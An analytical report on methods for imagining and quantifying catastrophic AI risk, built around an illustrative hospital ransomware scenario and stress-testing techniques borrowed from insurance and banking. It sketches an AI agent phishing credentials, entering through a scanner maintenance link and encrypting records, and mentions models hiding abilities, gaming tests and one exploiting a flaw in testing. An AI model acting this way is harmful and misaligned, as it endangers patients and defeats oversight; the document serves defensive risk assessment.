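Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that God alone knows. Criminals have already shut down hospitals, so an ordinary ransomware attack counts as observed. An agent that breaks in and deletes the backups might count as imagined. The scanner route belonged to the third class until somebody thought of it. Kaplan and Garrick's residual category stands for that third class.

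Events move between the classes in only one direction. Given enough time, we would learn of every event that has some chance of happening, but slowly and through actual disasters. Speculation is meant to provide some of that knowledge earlier. It also counters what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst harm on record.

The one-way movement depends on nobody forgetting an imagined event and on somebody having recorded it in enough detail to use. A company therefore needs to keep good records. If an engineer mentions the scanner route in a workshop and nobody writes it down, the provider will soon be as unaware of it as before.

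### What a catastrophic narrative must contain

In this method, a narrative is a chain of events that ends in a loss. Each link names an actor and the action that leads from one event to the next. The actors can be people, machines or nature, and people and machines can act jointly. Each event also has a context, such as the time, the place and the available equipment. The links run forward in time, and every event must be linked to at least one other.

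Here is the scanner route in that form, with invented details.

| Happening | Actor and action | Context |
|---|---|---|
| The criminals get a login from the maintenance firm | The agent writes convincing messages to the firm's staff | The firm uses the same login for all its customers |
| The agent reaches the scanners | It signs in over the firm's permanent connection | Friday evening; nobody at the hospital watches this connection |
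| The agent reaches the patient records | It moves across from the scanners | Scanners and records share a network |
| The records become unusable | The agent encrypts them | Sunday night, with few technicians on duty |
| The outage lasts 120 hours | The technicians restore the records, and the agent comes back through the firm | Nobody has told the firm |

Carpenter and colleagues add a condition meant to keep writers from leaving out any relevant step. As formally defined, it only compares a story with the events already in it, so it can't detect a step the writer never considered. It is more useful as an instruction to keep asking how the actor got from one point to the next.

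Details in the context column can suggest new scenarios. For example, if the firm uses one login for all its customers, the criminals can attack every hospital it serves on the same weekend. An entry that said only "attack through a supplier" would not have suggested this.

Carpenter and colleagues find a narrative most useful when at least one action is pivotal, meaning that the catastrophe would not have followed if a person or a machine had acted differently. In the table, for example, the hospital could have opened the firm's connection only on request. A narrative without a pivotal action may still help to estimate losses, but it does not show what anyone could do differently to prevent them.

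### The hypothetical bomb in Atlanta

Carpenter and colleagues took the idea from terrorism insurance. The US Treasury runs a programme that covers part of insurers' losses from terrorist attacks, and since 2016 it has collected data from insurers through regular "data calls". Every year's data call has included a new loss scenario for insurers to model (Federal Register, 2026).

In the 2024 call, the scenario for larger insurers was a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium in the centre of Atlanta. No such attack had happened in any city. The Treasury specified the street corner, the date and hour, the amounts of explosive and caesium, the wind, and the districts the material would reach. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, business interruption and workers' compensation. For workers' compensation, they could assume medical expenses for every employee in the zone.

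The precision lets each insurer look up which of its customers are in the affected area. But the text doesn't describe the bombers or explain how anyone got hold of the caesium, so it isn't the full narrative that Carpenter and colleagues require. These omissions hardly matter to the Treasury, which mainly wants to know the losses. An underwriter using the new method would also have to estimate the probability, and the text would provide very little information for that.

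In a June 2024 report, the U.S. Treasury noted that the frequency and severity of terrorist attacks are difficult to model because there have been so few. Many insurers also exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological damage from their policies, although state law obliges them to cover it in workers' compensation. In an earlier exercise about an attack on San Francisco, the losses insurers reported depended on what they covered as well as on the damage. Larger insurers reported greater losses from the conventional part of the attack, while captive insurers, which belong to the companies they insure, reported greater losses from the unconventional part.

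The same problem would arise with the hospital. According to the U.S. Treasury, the insurance market Lloyd's tightened its rules in May 2024 to require that standalone cyber-attack policies exclude losses from any state-backed attack. An underwriter could therefore correctly estimate the insured loss from such an attack at zero, even if the hospital stayed closed for five days. A provider that brings in underwriters for this work has to ask them to estimate all the harm, including harm to patients, which is well outside their usual business.

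### The six-step cycle

Carpenter and colleagues call the body that writes the scenarios the Agency. It could be an insurer, a non-profit organisation or part of a government. Each round of the process has six steps:

1. The Agency writes one narrative.
2. The underwriters estimate its probability over a given period and the loss if it happens.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real events and update their estimates for those.
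4. The Agency combines the estimates for imagined and observed events into one revised estimate of the risk.
5. It publishes the narrative and the revised estimate.
6. It writes a new narrative, and the process repeats from step 2.

Publishing a scenario lets other companies use it, but it informs attackers too. Carpenter and colleagues also worry that a misaligned AI system might favour harmful actions that its overseers have not yet described. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, and accept that this would make it harder for organisations to pool what they know.

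They prove that an optimal stopping point exists under their assumptions. The Agency should continue while the expected benefit of another round, in better estimates and new ways to prevent harm, exceeds its cost. That benefit depends on the next scenario, which nobody has imagined yet, so a provider cannot use the proof to set a stopping date. Statistical tests can give some indication of whether new scenarios are becoming rarer.

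### The loss model

For one type of catastrophe, Carpenter and colleagues describe the running total of gains and losses up to time t as:

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N)

The term αt is a steady trend and σw(t) is random fluctuation around it. N is the number of catastrophes so far, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes arrive at an average rate of λ per year and cause an average loss of ξ each, the expected catastrophic loss is λξ per year.

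Speculation concerns only the catastrophes. The method excludes the trend and the fluctuation by design, so it doesn't cover gradual harms. The model also assumes that one catastrophe doesn't make the next more likely. Carpenter and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, because a newly discovered way to break in may well lead to a series of attacks.

The total risk is the sum of the risks from observed, imagined and unimagined events. Nobody can estimate the last part, so the revised estimate in step 4 covers the other two:

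estimated yearly loss = λ_O ξ_O + λ_I ξ_I

Here O stands for observed events and I for imagined ones. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who relies on past events and doesn't speculate systematically. Such an analyst may still pick up some of the imagined risk by chance, and π is the probability of doing so. The analyst's error, relative to the speculative estimate, is then:

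error = (π − 1) λ_I ξ_I

The error is negative whenever π is below 1. Suppose the underwriters give the scanner route a yearly probability of 0.5% and an average outage of 120 hours (illustrative numbers again). That adds an expected 0.6 hours of outage per year. If the analyst has a 50% chance of noticing the route, the error is (0.5 − 1) × 0.6, or −0.3 hours per year. The analyst who doesn't speculate also underestimates how much losses can vary, because the missing events are rare and large.

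The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the paper's setup almost guarantees it. Carpenter and colleagues measure error against the speculative estimate rather than the true risk, and they assume in a footnote that the other analyst can't estimate the imagined events better than the speculator. They later allow the underwriters to misjudge the size of a loss, but only with errors that average zero.

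Suppose instead that the underwriters are alarmed and estimate the probability of the scanner route at 5% a year, when the true figure is 0.5%. Their estimate for the route is then 6 hours per year, which is 5.4 hours too high. The estimate of an analyst who has never heard of the route is only 0.6 hours too low. Carpenter and colleagues claim that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. That is true of the list of scenarios, which can only get longer, but not necessarily of the estimate's accuracy.

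In the model, longer, more detailed stories make the underwriters' loss estimates less noisy but don't correct a shared tendency to estimate too high or too low. The advantage of speculation also shrinks if other analysts improve on their own, so most of the benefit comes in the early rounds, when a single exaggerated scenario also has the most weight.

### Why writers and underwriters work separately

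Carpenter and colleagues take the danger of exaggeration seriously. They call an event a "red line event" if its expected loss would lead a regulator to ban or delay the use of AI. If writers and underwriters are equally alarmed, one frightening story can push the estimated loss over that threshold without good reason. Calmer, independent underwriters can give the same story a probability close to zero.

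There is also a psychological reason for the separation. People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, but each detail in the scanner story makes it less probable, because one more thing has to happen. Someone who has spent a week making the story convincing is therefore badly placed to judge how likely it is.

The separation helps only if the underwriters are better judges. In their formal argument, Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' estimates become more sceptical as the exaggeration grows, but they do not explain how this happens. Underwriters would probably need experience to develop this scepticism, and no one has a long record of pricing catastrophes caused by AI. Underwriters might also be too sceptical and dismiss a story because they have never paid a claim like it.

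A more practical difficulty is that a story this detailed has almost no chance of coming true exactly as written. Nobody needs to know the probability of a bomb at one street corner at eleven o'clock on one particular morning. Before asking for a probability, writers and underwriters have to agree which category of events the story represents, such as "any break-in through a supplier's permanent connection". The categories also mustn't overlap. A category for break-ins using stolen passwords would overlap with this one, because criminals could steal a supplier's password and use it to get in through the supplier's connection.

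### Exercises and games

Carpenter and colleagues expect some of the best new narratives to come from games in which the players compete. Workshops that aim for consensus tend to lose unusual ideas that have only one supporter. The team playing the criminals in a game can succeed without anyone's agreement if it finds a move that the defenders can't counter.

Researchers have used role-play and games to study AI risks. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND in which teams of researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. RAND reported that access to a language model made little appreciable difference to the teams' ability to develop viable weapons. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams might later have chosen something deadlier, or found other ways to do massive harm with the model. The exercise set the type of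 attack in advance, so it was better suited to measuring the model's contribution than to finding harms that nobody had listed. Games about a race between AI developers, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported on in 2025, fix less in advance, because the players' choices can lead to a crisis. Carpenter and colleagues regard such efforts as scattered and say that no institution carries them out regularly.

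In the hospital example, suppose the defenders announce that they have cut the hospital off from the internet. The attackers ask whether that includes the scanners' maintenance line, and nobody in the room knows. This question is more useful than the final score, but an umpire who has never heard of such a line may disallow the move. The organisers should record every move the umpire refuses and check those moves afterwards with people who know the equipment. They should also invite someone from a supplier, since players can only use connections that someone in the room knows about.

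### Open-ended red-teaming

Open-ended red-teaming is the kind of exploratory testing that the Code of Practice requires. Unlike the methods above, it can reveal model behavior that the testers hadn't imagined.

A recent surprise during testing was the incident at Meta in August 2026, when a model exploited a third party's security flaw. In the hospital example, a similar scenario could occur without criminals if the provider's own agent broke into the hospital's systems during a badly isolated test.

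Carpenter and colleagues point out that testers' imagination still limits red-teaming, because people choose the prompts, build the test environment and decide which hazards to look for. Open-ended testing also can't fully reveal the risks of a model that hides its abilities. Testers may also file odd behaviour as a software fault and fix it without telling the people who maintain the scenario set. A simple remedy is to add one question to every fault report about what could have happened if the model had done this outside the test.

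### Asking experts separately

Structured expert elicitation collects judgements without letting the loudest or most senior person decide. Each expert answers the same questions alone and in writing. A facilitator circulates the answers without names, the experts comment and revise, and the facilitator records any remaining disagreements. The Treasury's data call partly follows this pattern, since each insurer works out its own answer to the same scenario.

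To find new scenarios, the facilitator should collect the experts' own lists before showing them the provider's, because people who have read a list tend to add variations on it. The number of experts who name a scenario is a poor guide to its value here. If nine out of ten mention stolen passwords, the provider already knows about those. A scenario that only a hospital scanner technician mentions is more likely to be worth following up.

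Collecting answers separately doesn't solve the Lucretius problem, since ten experts who remember the same incidents can extrapolate from them independently. Carpenter and colleagues add that people may prefer dramatic events, or risks that their own profession understands. Rewording the question can help a little. The facilitator can tell the experts that the network has been down for five days and that none of the listed scenarios occurred, and ask what happened, rather than what might go wrong. The experts then have to explain an outage that their usual examples don't cover.

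### Scenarios written by language models

Language models can produce candidate scenarios far faster than people can. The clearest test among these sources comes from finance. In *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, Soleimani (2025) had two small models write economic crisis scenarios for the seven G7 countries. Each scenario included figures for growth, inflation and interest rates, a written rationale, and a list of sectors at risk. The study used 30 versions of the prompt and four set-ups, which differed in whether the model also received recent news or data on similar countries, for a total of 7 × 30 × 4 = 840 intended scenarios per run.

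A filter then removed implausible results. Of the 840 scenarios, 627 survived in one run of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 617 in another, but only 307 survived with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The losses implied by the surviving scenarios varied mainly with the choice of investments and the wording of the prompt. Adding country data or news made little difference.

All of the hundreds of surviving scenarios had to describe their crisis with the same three figures, so their number is weak evidence of broad coverage. The filter also rejected any scenario with inflation above 20% or a change in growth of more than 10 percentage points. Such limits remove nonsense, but they can also remove the unprecedented events that the model was used to find. Soleimani did not compare the results directly with the scenarios that banks and regulators already use, so it is unclear how many were new. He recommends the system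 as a source of suggestions for a risk committee to screen and edit.

Language models learn from published text, so a model asked how AI might cause a catastrophe is likely to repeat the bioweapon and power-grid stories common in the literature, with new names and places. Because these stories come from the same sources as a provider's list, they don't independently confirm it. It may also be unwise to rely on a model's own account of how it could escape control, since the model might leave something out.

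A language model's speed is more useful on more specific tasks. The model could try to write a believable five-day outage for each of the 183 combinations that the pruning rules removed, while a human reviewer would have time for only a sample. Given the list of factors, it could also propose a missing one and write a scenario that depends on it. People then have to check whether each scenario could happen in a real hospital and whether it differs from published ones in more than its details.

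### A rule for admitting new scenarios

All these methods produce more candidates than anyone can study. A provider therefore needs a rule for what enters the set, and it should write the rule before it sees the candidates. A workable one is to admit a scenario if it meets three conditions:

- Every step has an actor and a means, and nobody has shown with evidence that a step is impossible.
- At least one safeguard that would stop the similar scenarios already in the set would not stop this one.
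- At the highest probability that the estimators consider reasonable, it could change the verdict on the risk or call for a new safeguard.

The rule does not require a precedent or a majority, because requiring either would favour familiar harms. The second condition excludes scenarios that differ from an existing one only in details such as the hospital's name or the day of the week. For the third condition, people who did not write the scenario should make the estimate and give it as a range.

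The scanner route qualifies. Better email filters and promptly updating the hospital's servers would not close the maintenance firm's connection. If the estimators put the route's yearly probability between 0.1% and 0.5%, the upper end raises the total from 0.6% to 1.1%, above the 1% tolerance. The provider therefore has to include the route, even though the lower end would keep the total within the tolerance.

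The provider should still record candidates that fail only the third condition and add up their estimated probabilities. Five scenarios at 0.1% each would also take the total to 1.1%, although none could alone. When the sum reaches the remaining margin, here 0.4 percentage points, the provider should admit them as a group. It should also date and explain every rejection, because a step that is impossible today may become possible when somebody publishes a new tool.

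## Choosing which scenarios to run and how severe to make them

Even with a strict admission rule, a provider may have dozens of scenarios, and it can run only a few of them in full. One rehearsal of the hospital attack would take everyone involved at least a day. The scenarios that aren't run still count towards the total risk, but nobody finds out whether the safeguards would hold in them. So the provider must choose which scenarios to run and how severe to make each one.

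### Severe yet plausible

Bank supervisors have long faced the same choice. In a typical stress test, the supervisor describes an economic crisis, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and works out how much capital the banks would lose. The usual standard is that the scenario must be severe yet plausible, because a mild scenario exposes no weaknesses and managers can dismiss the results of an absurd one.

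Breuer, Jandacka and colleagues (2008), in *Macro Stress and Worst Case Analysis*, pointed out that the International Monetary Fund asked for "exceptional but plausible" scenarios, although neither word had a clear definition. Mokinski (2017), in *A Severity Function Approach to Scenario Selection*, calls a scenario severe if it is expected to worsen the stress test's results, and plausible if its probability is not negligible.

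In *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios*, a November 2025 article for the European Central Bank (ECB), Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues define severity as the size of the stress compared with a reference such as past crises. They keep it separate from banks' losses, because a severe recession may cost little to a bank with few loans in the sectors that suffer.

Their definition is more useful for AI. Under it, an attack on the hospital by professional criminals with an unrestricted agent is severe even if good backups get the hospital running again within hours. Analysts who graded severity by the length of the outage would call this attack mild and might stop rehearsing it, even though they need to rehearse it to learn whether the backups work.

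Figueres and colleagues measure severity in two ways. For the backward-looking measure, they place the new scenario on a scale where 0 is the average of the milder past crises and 100 is the worst one. For the forward-looking measure, they use a statistical model of eight variables, including output, unemployment and house prices, for each euro-area country. They calculate how far the model's random shocks must shift from the official forecast to reproduce the scenario. The result runs from 0.5, for no shift, to 1, for an extreme one. They treat 0.8 as a sensible minimum for a scenario meant to be severe but plausible.

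The EU-wide stress test scenarios scored 0.81 for 2020, about 0.93 for 2023 and close to 0.90 for 2025. On this measure, 2023 was slightly more severe than 2025, but the order reverses once the calculation includes the state of the economy at the start. Financial stress was already high in 2022, when the 2023 scenario begins, so a deep recession was more likely. The 2025 scenario starts from calmer conditions, so its recession is more extreme relative to the model's range of possible outcomes.

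AI scenarios need the same correction. Assuming that an agent could carry out a whole intrusion by itself would have been extreme a few years ago and is much less so now. A severity rating should therefore include its date and the capabilities assumed, and forecasts can help to update those assumptions.

The forward-looking number measures both severity and implausibility, since a larger shock makes a scenario worse and less likely. Supervisors still have to decide how severe and implausible a scenario to use.

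### The worst scenario within a set distance

*How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) turned the standard into a calculation. The analyst decides how far from normal conditions a scenario may lie, then searches all scenarios within that distance for the one that causes the greatest loss.

They use the Mahalanobis distance:

d(r) = √[(r − μ)ᵀ Cov⁻¹ (r − μ)]

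Here r is the list of factor values in the scenario, μ is the list of their averages, and Cov is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each factor varies and how the factors move together. For a single factor, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several factors, a scenario in which they follow their usual pattern of moving together counts as closer to normal than one in which they move against it.

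Take two factors in the hospital example, the criminals' skill (x) and the hospital's delay in noticing them (y). Both are standardised, so each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the loss is 2x + y and the distance limit is 2 (all illustrative numbers). If the factors are independent, the permitted scenarios fill a circle of radius 2. The greatest loss in it is at x = 1.79 and y = 0.89:

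worst loss = 2 × √(2² + 1²) = 4.47

Skilled criminals hide their traces better, however, so the two factors probably rise together. With a correlation of 0.5, the circle becomes an ellipse that stretches towards scenarios in which both are high. The worst point moves to x = 1.89 and y = 1.51:

worst loss = 2 × √(2² + 1² + 2 × 0.5 × 2 × 1) = 2 × √7 = 5.29

An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the worst loss by about 15%.

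Correlation also matters for the factors that a scenario leaves unspecified. Suppose a writer sets the criminals' skill at 2 and leaves the delay at its normal value of 0. With a correlation of 0.5, that scenario has a loss of 4 and a distance of 2.31, which is over the limit. Changing the delay to 1, its expected value given that level of skill, makes the scenario both worse and more plausible, because the loss rises to 5 and the distance falls to 2. Breuer and colleagues prove that setting the unspecified factors to their expected values, given the specified ones, always produces the most plausible version of the scenario, provided the factors follow one of the standard distributions of risk management.

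Some analysts set the limit as a probability instead. If the factors are normally distributed, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, and *A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress-testing* (2018) uses this to search the region that covers a chosen share of outcomes. The paper deals with financial correlations, where the number of factors is part of the model. But the share covered by a given distance depends on how finely the analyst divides the system. A distance of 2 covers 86% of outcomes with two factors and only 5% with ten. Breuer and colleagues describe two managers with the same bonds, one using 150 factors and the other 310. If both search a 95% region, the second finds a maximum loss 1.4 times as high. Breuer and colleagues therefore fix the distance, so that adding irrelevant factors leaves the worst case unchanged.

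The test case was a set of 100 loans of €10,000 each, which borrowers had to repay in Swiss francs. The bank expected a profit of about €16,000. In a hand-picked scenario where the economy shrank by 3%, a distance of 5.42 from normal, the expected profit for the riskier borrowers barely changed, at €15,950. The worst scenario at the same distance produced an expected loss of €98,101, more than the 8% of capital that regulators required the bank to hold against the loans. The danger came from the exchange rate, because a much stronger franc increases what borrowers owe in euros and causes many of them to default. For similar loans in euros, the recession scenario was nearly as bad as the worst case, so how well a hand-picked scenario reveals the danger can depend on the portfolio.

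The franc loans also show that scaling up a mild scenario can miss the worst severe one. The worst case within a distance of 2 was a weaker franc, which slightly reduced the bank's margin, but within a distance of 4 it was a much stronger franc. For a hospital, the worst one-day outage might be one that starts during the busiest hour in the emergency department. In a five-day outage, whether staff can still work on paper may matter more than when the outage starts.

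Breuer and colleagues also moved each factor to its worst value separately. For the riskier franc loans, at a distance of 4, the separate losses added up to only about 66% of the loss when all the factors moved together. The hospital's fault tree is a more extreme case, because neither late detection nor the loss of the backups causes a long outage alone. An analyst who stressed one factor at a time would conclude that the hospital was safe.

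Breuer and colleagues write in their introduction that the method misses no harmful but plausible scenario "in a model of portfolio risk". Their conclusion repeats the claim without that essential restriction. The search can find combinations that have never occurred, but it only combines factors in the model, so it can't find the scanner route.

### What AI lacks for this calculation

The calculation needs averages, variances and correlations, which economists estimate from decades of data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) notes that little data exists on harms directly attributable to AI. It treats biological weapons as a partial exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound on their frequency.

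Data on more incidents would not fully solve the problem. Last year's incidents involved older models, and criminals change their methods once defenders respond, so the correlations may not last. Many factors also have no natural scale, so the difference between a stolen password and an unpatched server, for example, can't be measured in standard deviations.

Statistical extrapolation can help where some record exists. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) describes a way to make observed cases more severe while preserving the combinations of factors that cause large losses. The method worked in experiments on two models of financial networks. Analysts might use it to generate more severe versions of ordinary ransomware outages, but these would have the same causes as the recorded ones.

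Expert judgement is the main substitute. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) began *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* by choosing nine cyber-attack scenarios over several rounds with four security experts. The underlying method divides attacks by attacker, target and means, and keeps the most relevant combinations. They used intelligence on past attacks to set a baseline without AI. Human experts, and language models acting as experts, then estimated how much AI would add to that baseline, given a model's scores on two standard tests of hacking ability.

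Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. Rough estimates may still be good enough for choosing what to rehearse, which is less demanding than setting a probability. A bigger weakness is the word "relevant", which nuclear waste specialists also used without agreeing on its meaning. A provider that selects scenarios this way should record whether it chose each one for its probability, its harm or the safeguard it tests.

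The number of unusual conditions a scenario needs is a crude proxy for distance. A scenario that needs a stolen copy of the model, a holiday weekend and a failed backup has three. Conditions that tend to occur together, such as skilled criminals and late detection, should count as one. The count is not a probability, but people who use it have to explain why they consider one scenario more far-fetched than another.

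### Reverse stress-testing

A reverse stress test starts from an unacceptable outcome whose severity the supervisor or provider has set. Analysts then work back to find plausible conditions that would produce it.

The ECB's supervisors ran a large exercise of this kind with 110 banks in 2026. Each bank had to design a geopolitical crisis that would reduce its main capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points, according to ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026). The target was based on the previous 15 to 20 years, when the median loss among EU banking sectors that lost capital in a given year was around 2.25 to 2.5 points.

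The banks produced very different crises, involving wars, sanctions, broken supply chains and cyber-attacks, and needed shocks of very different sizes to reach the target. ECB Banking Supervision points out that a bank needing an implausibly large shock may be safe, or may have a model that underestimates the effects of shocks. Similarly, if an AI provider's analysts can reach a 72-hour outage only through a string of coincidences, the safeguards could be excellent, or the analysts could have left out simpler ways for it to happen.

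The two-factor example can also be run in reverse, by starting with an unacceptable loss, say 6, and finding the nearest scenario that causes it. That scenario lies at a distance of 2.68 if the factors are independent, but only 2.27 if their correlation is 0.5. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) likewise looks for the most likely scenario that breaches a bank's capital limit. It then adds others that are nearly as likely, because looking at only one scenario could miss other weaknesses. In the hospital example, a stolen staff password and the scanner route might be almost equally likely ways to reach 72 hours, and a test that stopped at the likelier one would miss the other.

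Reverse testing is the better starting point when people agree on what they can't accept but not on what might cause it, or when the outcome has many possible causes. It also helps when a team keeps passing its usual scenarios, because the team then has to explain how a failure could happen. For the hospital, it can show how unreliable the backups would have to be before the yearly risk exceeded the tolerance. Starting from a scenario works better for checking a particular safeguard, or for gradual harms that have no clear point where they become unacceptable.

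To recover, about 59% of the banks would suspend or cut dividends and 40% would sell loans or other assets, but ECB Banking Supervision warns that such measures may work less well if many banks take them at once. It had also forbidden the banks to assume government support beyond what governments had already approved. Similarly, hospitals might all plan to call the same security firm or to send their patients to one another. A scenario should therefore include only outside help that somebody has already agreed to provide, and should allow for other hospitals needing it too.

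### Scoring scenarios for quality

A provider can screen its scenarios for basic quality before running them. *The Scenario Culture* lists five conditions for a good set: the scenarios should be plausible, relevant, internally consistent and clearly different from one another, and they should challenge conventional views.

Poudyal (2026), in *Stress-testing university AI governance*, put numbers on a screen of this kind. The study, completed in August 2026, tested whether the public rules of five universities in Western Australia could handle 15 scenarios involving AI. Poudyal scored each scenario from 0 to 2 on eight criteria:

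- the evidence behind it
- whether its time horizon is plausible
- its relevance to higher education
- how distinct it is from the others
- whether it raises a question of governance
- whether it continues the step-by-step increase in the AI's independence
- whether it avoids undisciplined speculation about the future
- whether the universities' documents could apply to it

A scenario needed at least 12 of the 16 points and no zeros, so it could fall one point short on up to four criteria. Every scenario Poudyal kept scored 15 or 16.

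The high scores are weaker evidence than they look because Poudyal wrote the scenarios and was also the study's only coder, and anyone who writes with the criteria in mind should score well on them. Poudyal states that the screen shows conformity with the protocol, not external validation, and that the scenarios don't exhaust the plausible futures of AI. Missing scenarios aren't scored, so 15 scenarios could get perfect scores even if the set had a large gap. The screen may even widen the gap, since a criterion that rewards existing evidence lowers the scores of unprecedented events. It would be safer to treat a low evidence score as a reason to investigate a scenario than as a reason to reject it.

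The study's way of raising severity is more useful because it requires no probabilities. Each of the five scenario families keeps the activity recognisable while the AI becomes more independent, first assisting a person, then carrying out a delegated task, and finally acting with standing authority. The breakpoint is the first level at which the rules fail. Poudyal checked each of the 15 scenarios against the documents of all five universities, making 75 cases. The documents gave a complete route to a decision in 16 of 25 cases at the lowest level, 4 of 25 at the middle level and none at the highest.

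A provider could test the hospital's response in the same way, first with an agent that advises the criminals, then with one that carries out steps they choose, and finally with one that runs the whole attack. The breakpoint would show how much more capable an agent has to become before the response fails, but not how likely such an attack is.

### A rule for choosing what to run

To choose scenarios, analysts can group them by the last safeguard that could still have kept the outage under 72 hours. They then run the scenario in each group that puts the most strain on that safeguard. They also reserve at least one place for the most harmful scenario, however low its estimated probability.

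In the hospital example, the analysts have the scanner route and the 12 scenarios left after pruning. Suppose they also include the cautious shutdown, in which the technicians keep the network off for four days, and an attack on twenty hospitals through the same maintenance firm. The rule reduces these 15 scenarios to five runs.

| Last safeguard | Scenarios in the group | Scenario to run |
|---|---|---|
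| Protection of the backups | 6 | The agent enters through an unpatched server and deletes the backups; the hospital notices only when its systems fail |
| Speed of restoring the systems | 6 | The criminals use a stolen password; the hospital notices only when its systems fail, and its intact backups are slow to restore |
| Control of suppliers' connections | 1 | The agent returns through the scanners' maintenance firm after the technicians have restored the records |
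| Procedure for reconnecting the network | 1 | The technicians disconnect the network early, but nobody can confirm that the agent has gone |
| Regional plan for moving patients | 1 | The agent closes twenty hospitals in one weekend |

The attack on twenty hospitals takes the reserved place because no other run tests what happens when ambulances have nowhere to go. A ranking by expected loss would put it behind the ordinary one-day outage in the first table of scenarios. If the attack has a yearly probability of 0.005% and each hospital stays down for 120 hours, its expected loss is 0.12 hospital-hours a year, compared with 0.48 for the outage.

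Grouping saves effort only if the scenarios in a group test the same thing. The franc loans showed that a more severe case can involve a different danger, so the analysts should check that a safeguard for the hardest scenario would also work in the milder ones. Keeping a copy of the backups offline, for example, should help in all six scenarios where the agent deletes them. If the safeguard fails in the hardest scenario, the analysts should run a milder one to find out where it starts to fail.

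The people who operate the safeguards shouldn't make the final selection alone. *The Scenario Culture* recommends having independent experts design scenarios, because planners tend to choose familiar ones they are confident they can handle. The same tendency could affect which scenarios get rehearsed. An outsider could fill the reserved place and pick one more scenario at random from those the rule left out.

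## Running a scenario and estimating the harm

After choosing a scenario, the analysts rehearse it to find where people's responses fail. The rehearsal also provides some of the numbers they need to estimate how often the attack is likely to succeed. The calculation then shows which numbers affect that estimate most.

### Splitting the attack into steps

A severe outage occurs only if criminals attempt an attack, the model is capable enough to carry it out, the provider's safeguards fail, the hospital's defences fail, and recovery takes more than 72 hours. Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. A hospital that stops nine out of ten ordinary attacks may stop a smaller share of attacks by criminals skilled enough to get past the provider's safeguards.

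The analysts also have to define an attempt. Murray and colleagues distinguish an attack, which has one target, from a campaign, which may have thousands. Retries also matter, because a jailbreak that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten independent tries. Here, an attempt means everything one group does against one hospital network, including all its retries.

A single network has too few attempts for convenient arithmetic, so suppose a country has ten such networks. The tolerance of 1% a year for each network is then 0.1 severe outages a year across all ten.

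| Step | Illustrative value | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals attempt an attack | 20 a year | Data on attackers |
| The model is capable enough | 0.5 | Capability evaluation; human uplift study |
| The provider's safeguards fail | 0.1 | Safeguard test |
| The hospital's defences fail | 0.2 | Expert judgement, helped by trial break-ins |
| Recovery takes more than 72 hours | 0.25 | Expert judgement, helped by the rehearsal |

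### What each kind of evidence can support

Data on attackers can show which attacks are common, but they are a poor guide to how many attempts fail. Murray and colleagues point out that criminals publish little, and mostly about their successes, while victims can report only the attacks they detect. Even successful attacks are hard to count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) looked for the yearly number of AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms and the number that led to data breaches, but found no public source with complete figures. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches covered more than 31,000 incidents in 145 countries, but identified only 50 breaches at large organisations in this sector. The figure of 20 attempts a year would therefore need a wide range.

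A capability evaluation tests what the model can do, often with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns against treating high capability as high risk. A model that scores below the leaders on general tests may still help with cyber-attacks, so the study recommends adding tests aimed at specific harms. But fixed tests of either kind may miss harmful behaviour that nobody foresaw, and expert adversaries may get round them. A provider might also game a test or hold back a model's performance. A good score on realistic hacking tasks is therefore fairly strong evidence for raising the 0.5, and a poor score is weaker evidence for lowering it.

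In a human uplift study, one group of people attempts a task with the model and another group attempts it without. This is closer to what the analysts need because it measures what the model adds to people's existing abilities. However, these studies are expensive, and their results apply only to the model tested. Murray and colleagues add that nobody can run a realistic study of the most capable state hackers attacking espionage targets. In the hospital example, a study with students would provide some evidence about amateurs but little about an experienced ransomware group.

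A safeguard test measures how often testers get past the provider's refusals, filters and monitoring. Suppose they make 30 independent attempts and the safeguards stop them all. If the safeguards' true failure rate were 0.1, this would still happen about 4% of the time, so 30 stopped attempts only just support a claim that the rate is below 0.1, and only for the methods the testers tried. Vanschoren notes that many models fail more than 10% of the time on AI Luminate, a public benchmark of resistance to dangerous requests. Those requests differ from a whole attack on a hospital, but the results suggest that 0.1 is not obviously pessimistic.

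The testers' access also matters. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes weighting each hour of testing by the tester's independence and access to the model. For fully independent testers, 100 hours with access to the model's internals would count as 100 hours, while 100 hours through the public interface would count as 20. Mehta calls the weights placeholders, but the adjustment is useful because outside testers often get less access than the provider's own staff.

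The last two steps depend on the hospital. In the rehearsal, technicians restore a copy of the patient records from backups while someone records the time. If this takes 60 hours, the analysts know that recovery within 72 hours is possible at that hospital when staff know the exercise is coming, but not how often recovery would take longer across ten networks. Experts still have to estimate the 0.25, and the rehearsal gives them a better starting point than a guess.

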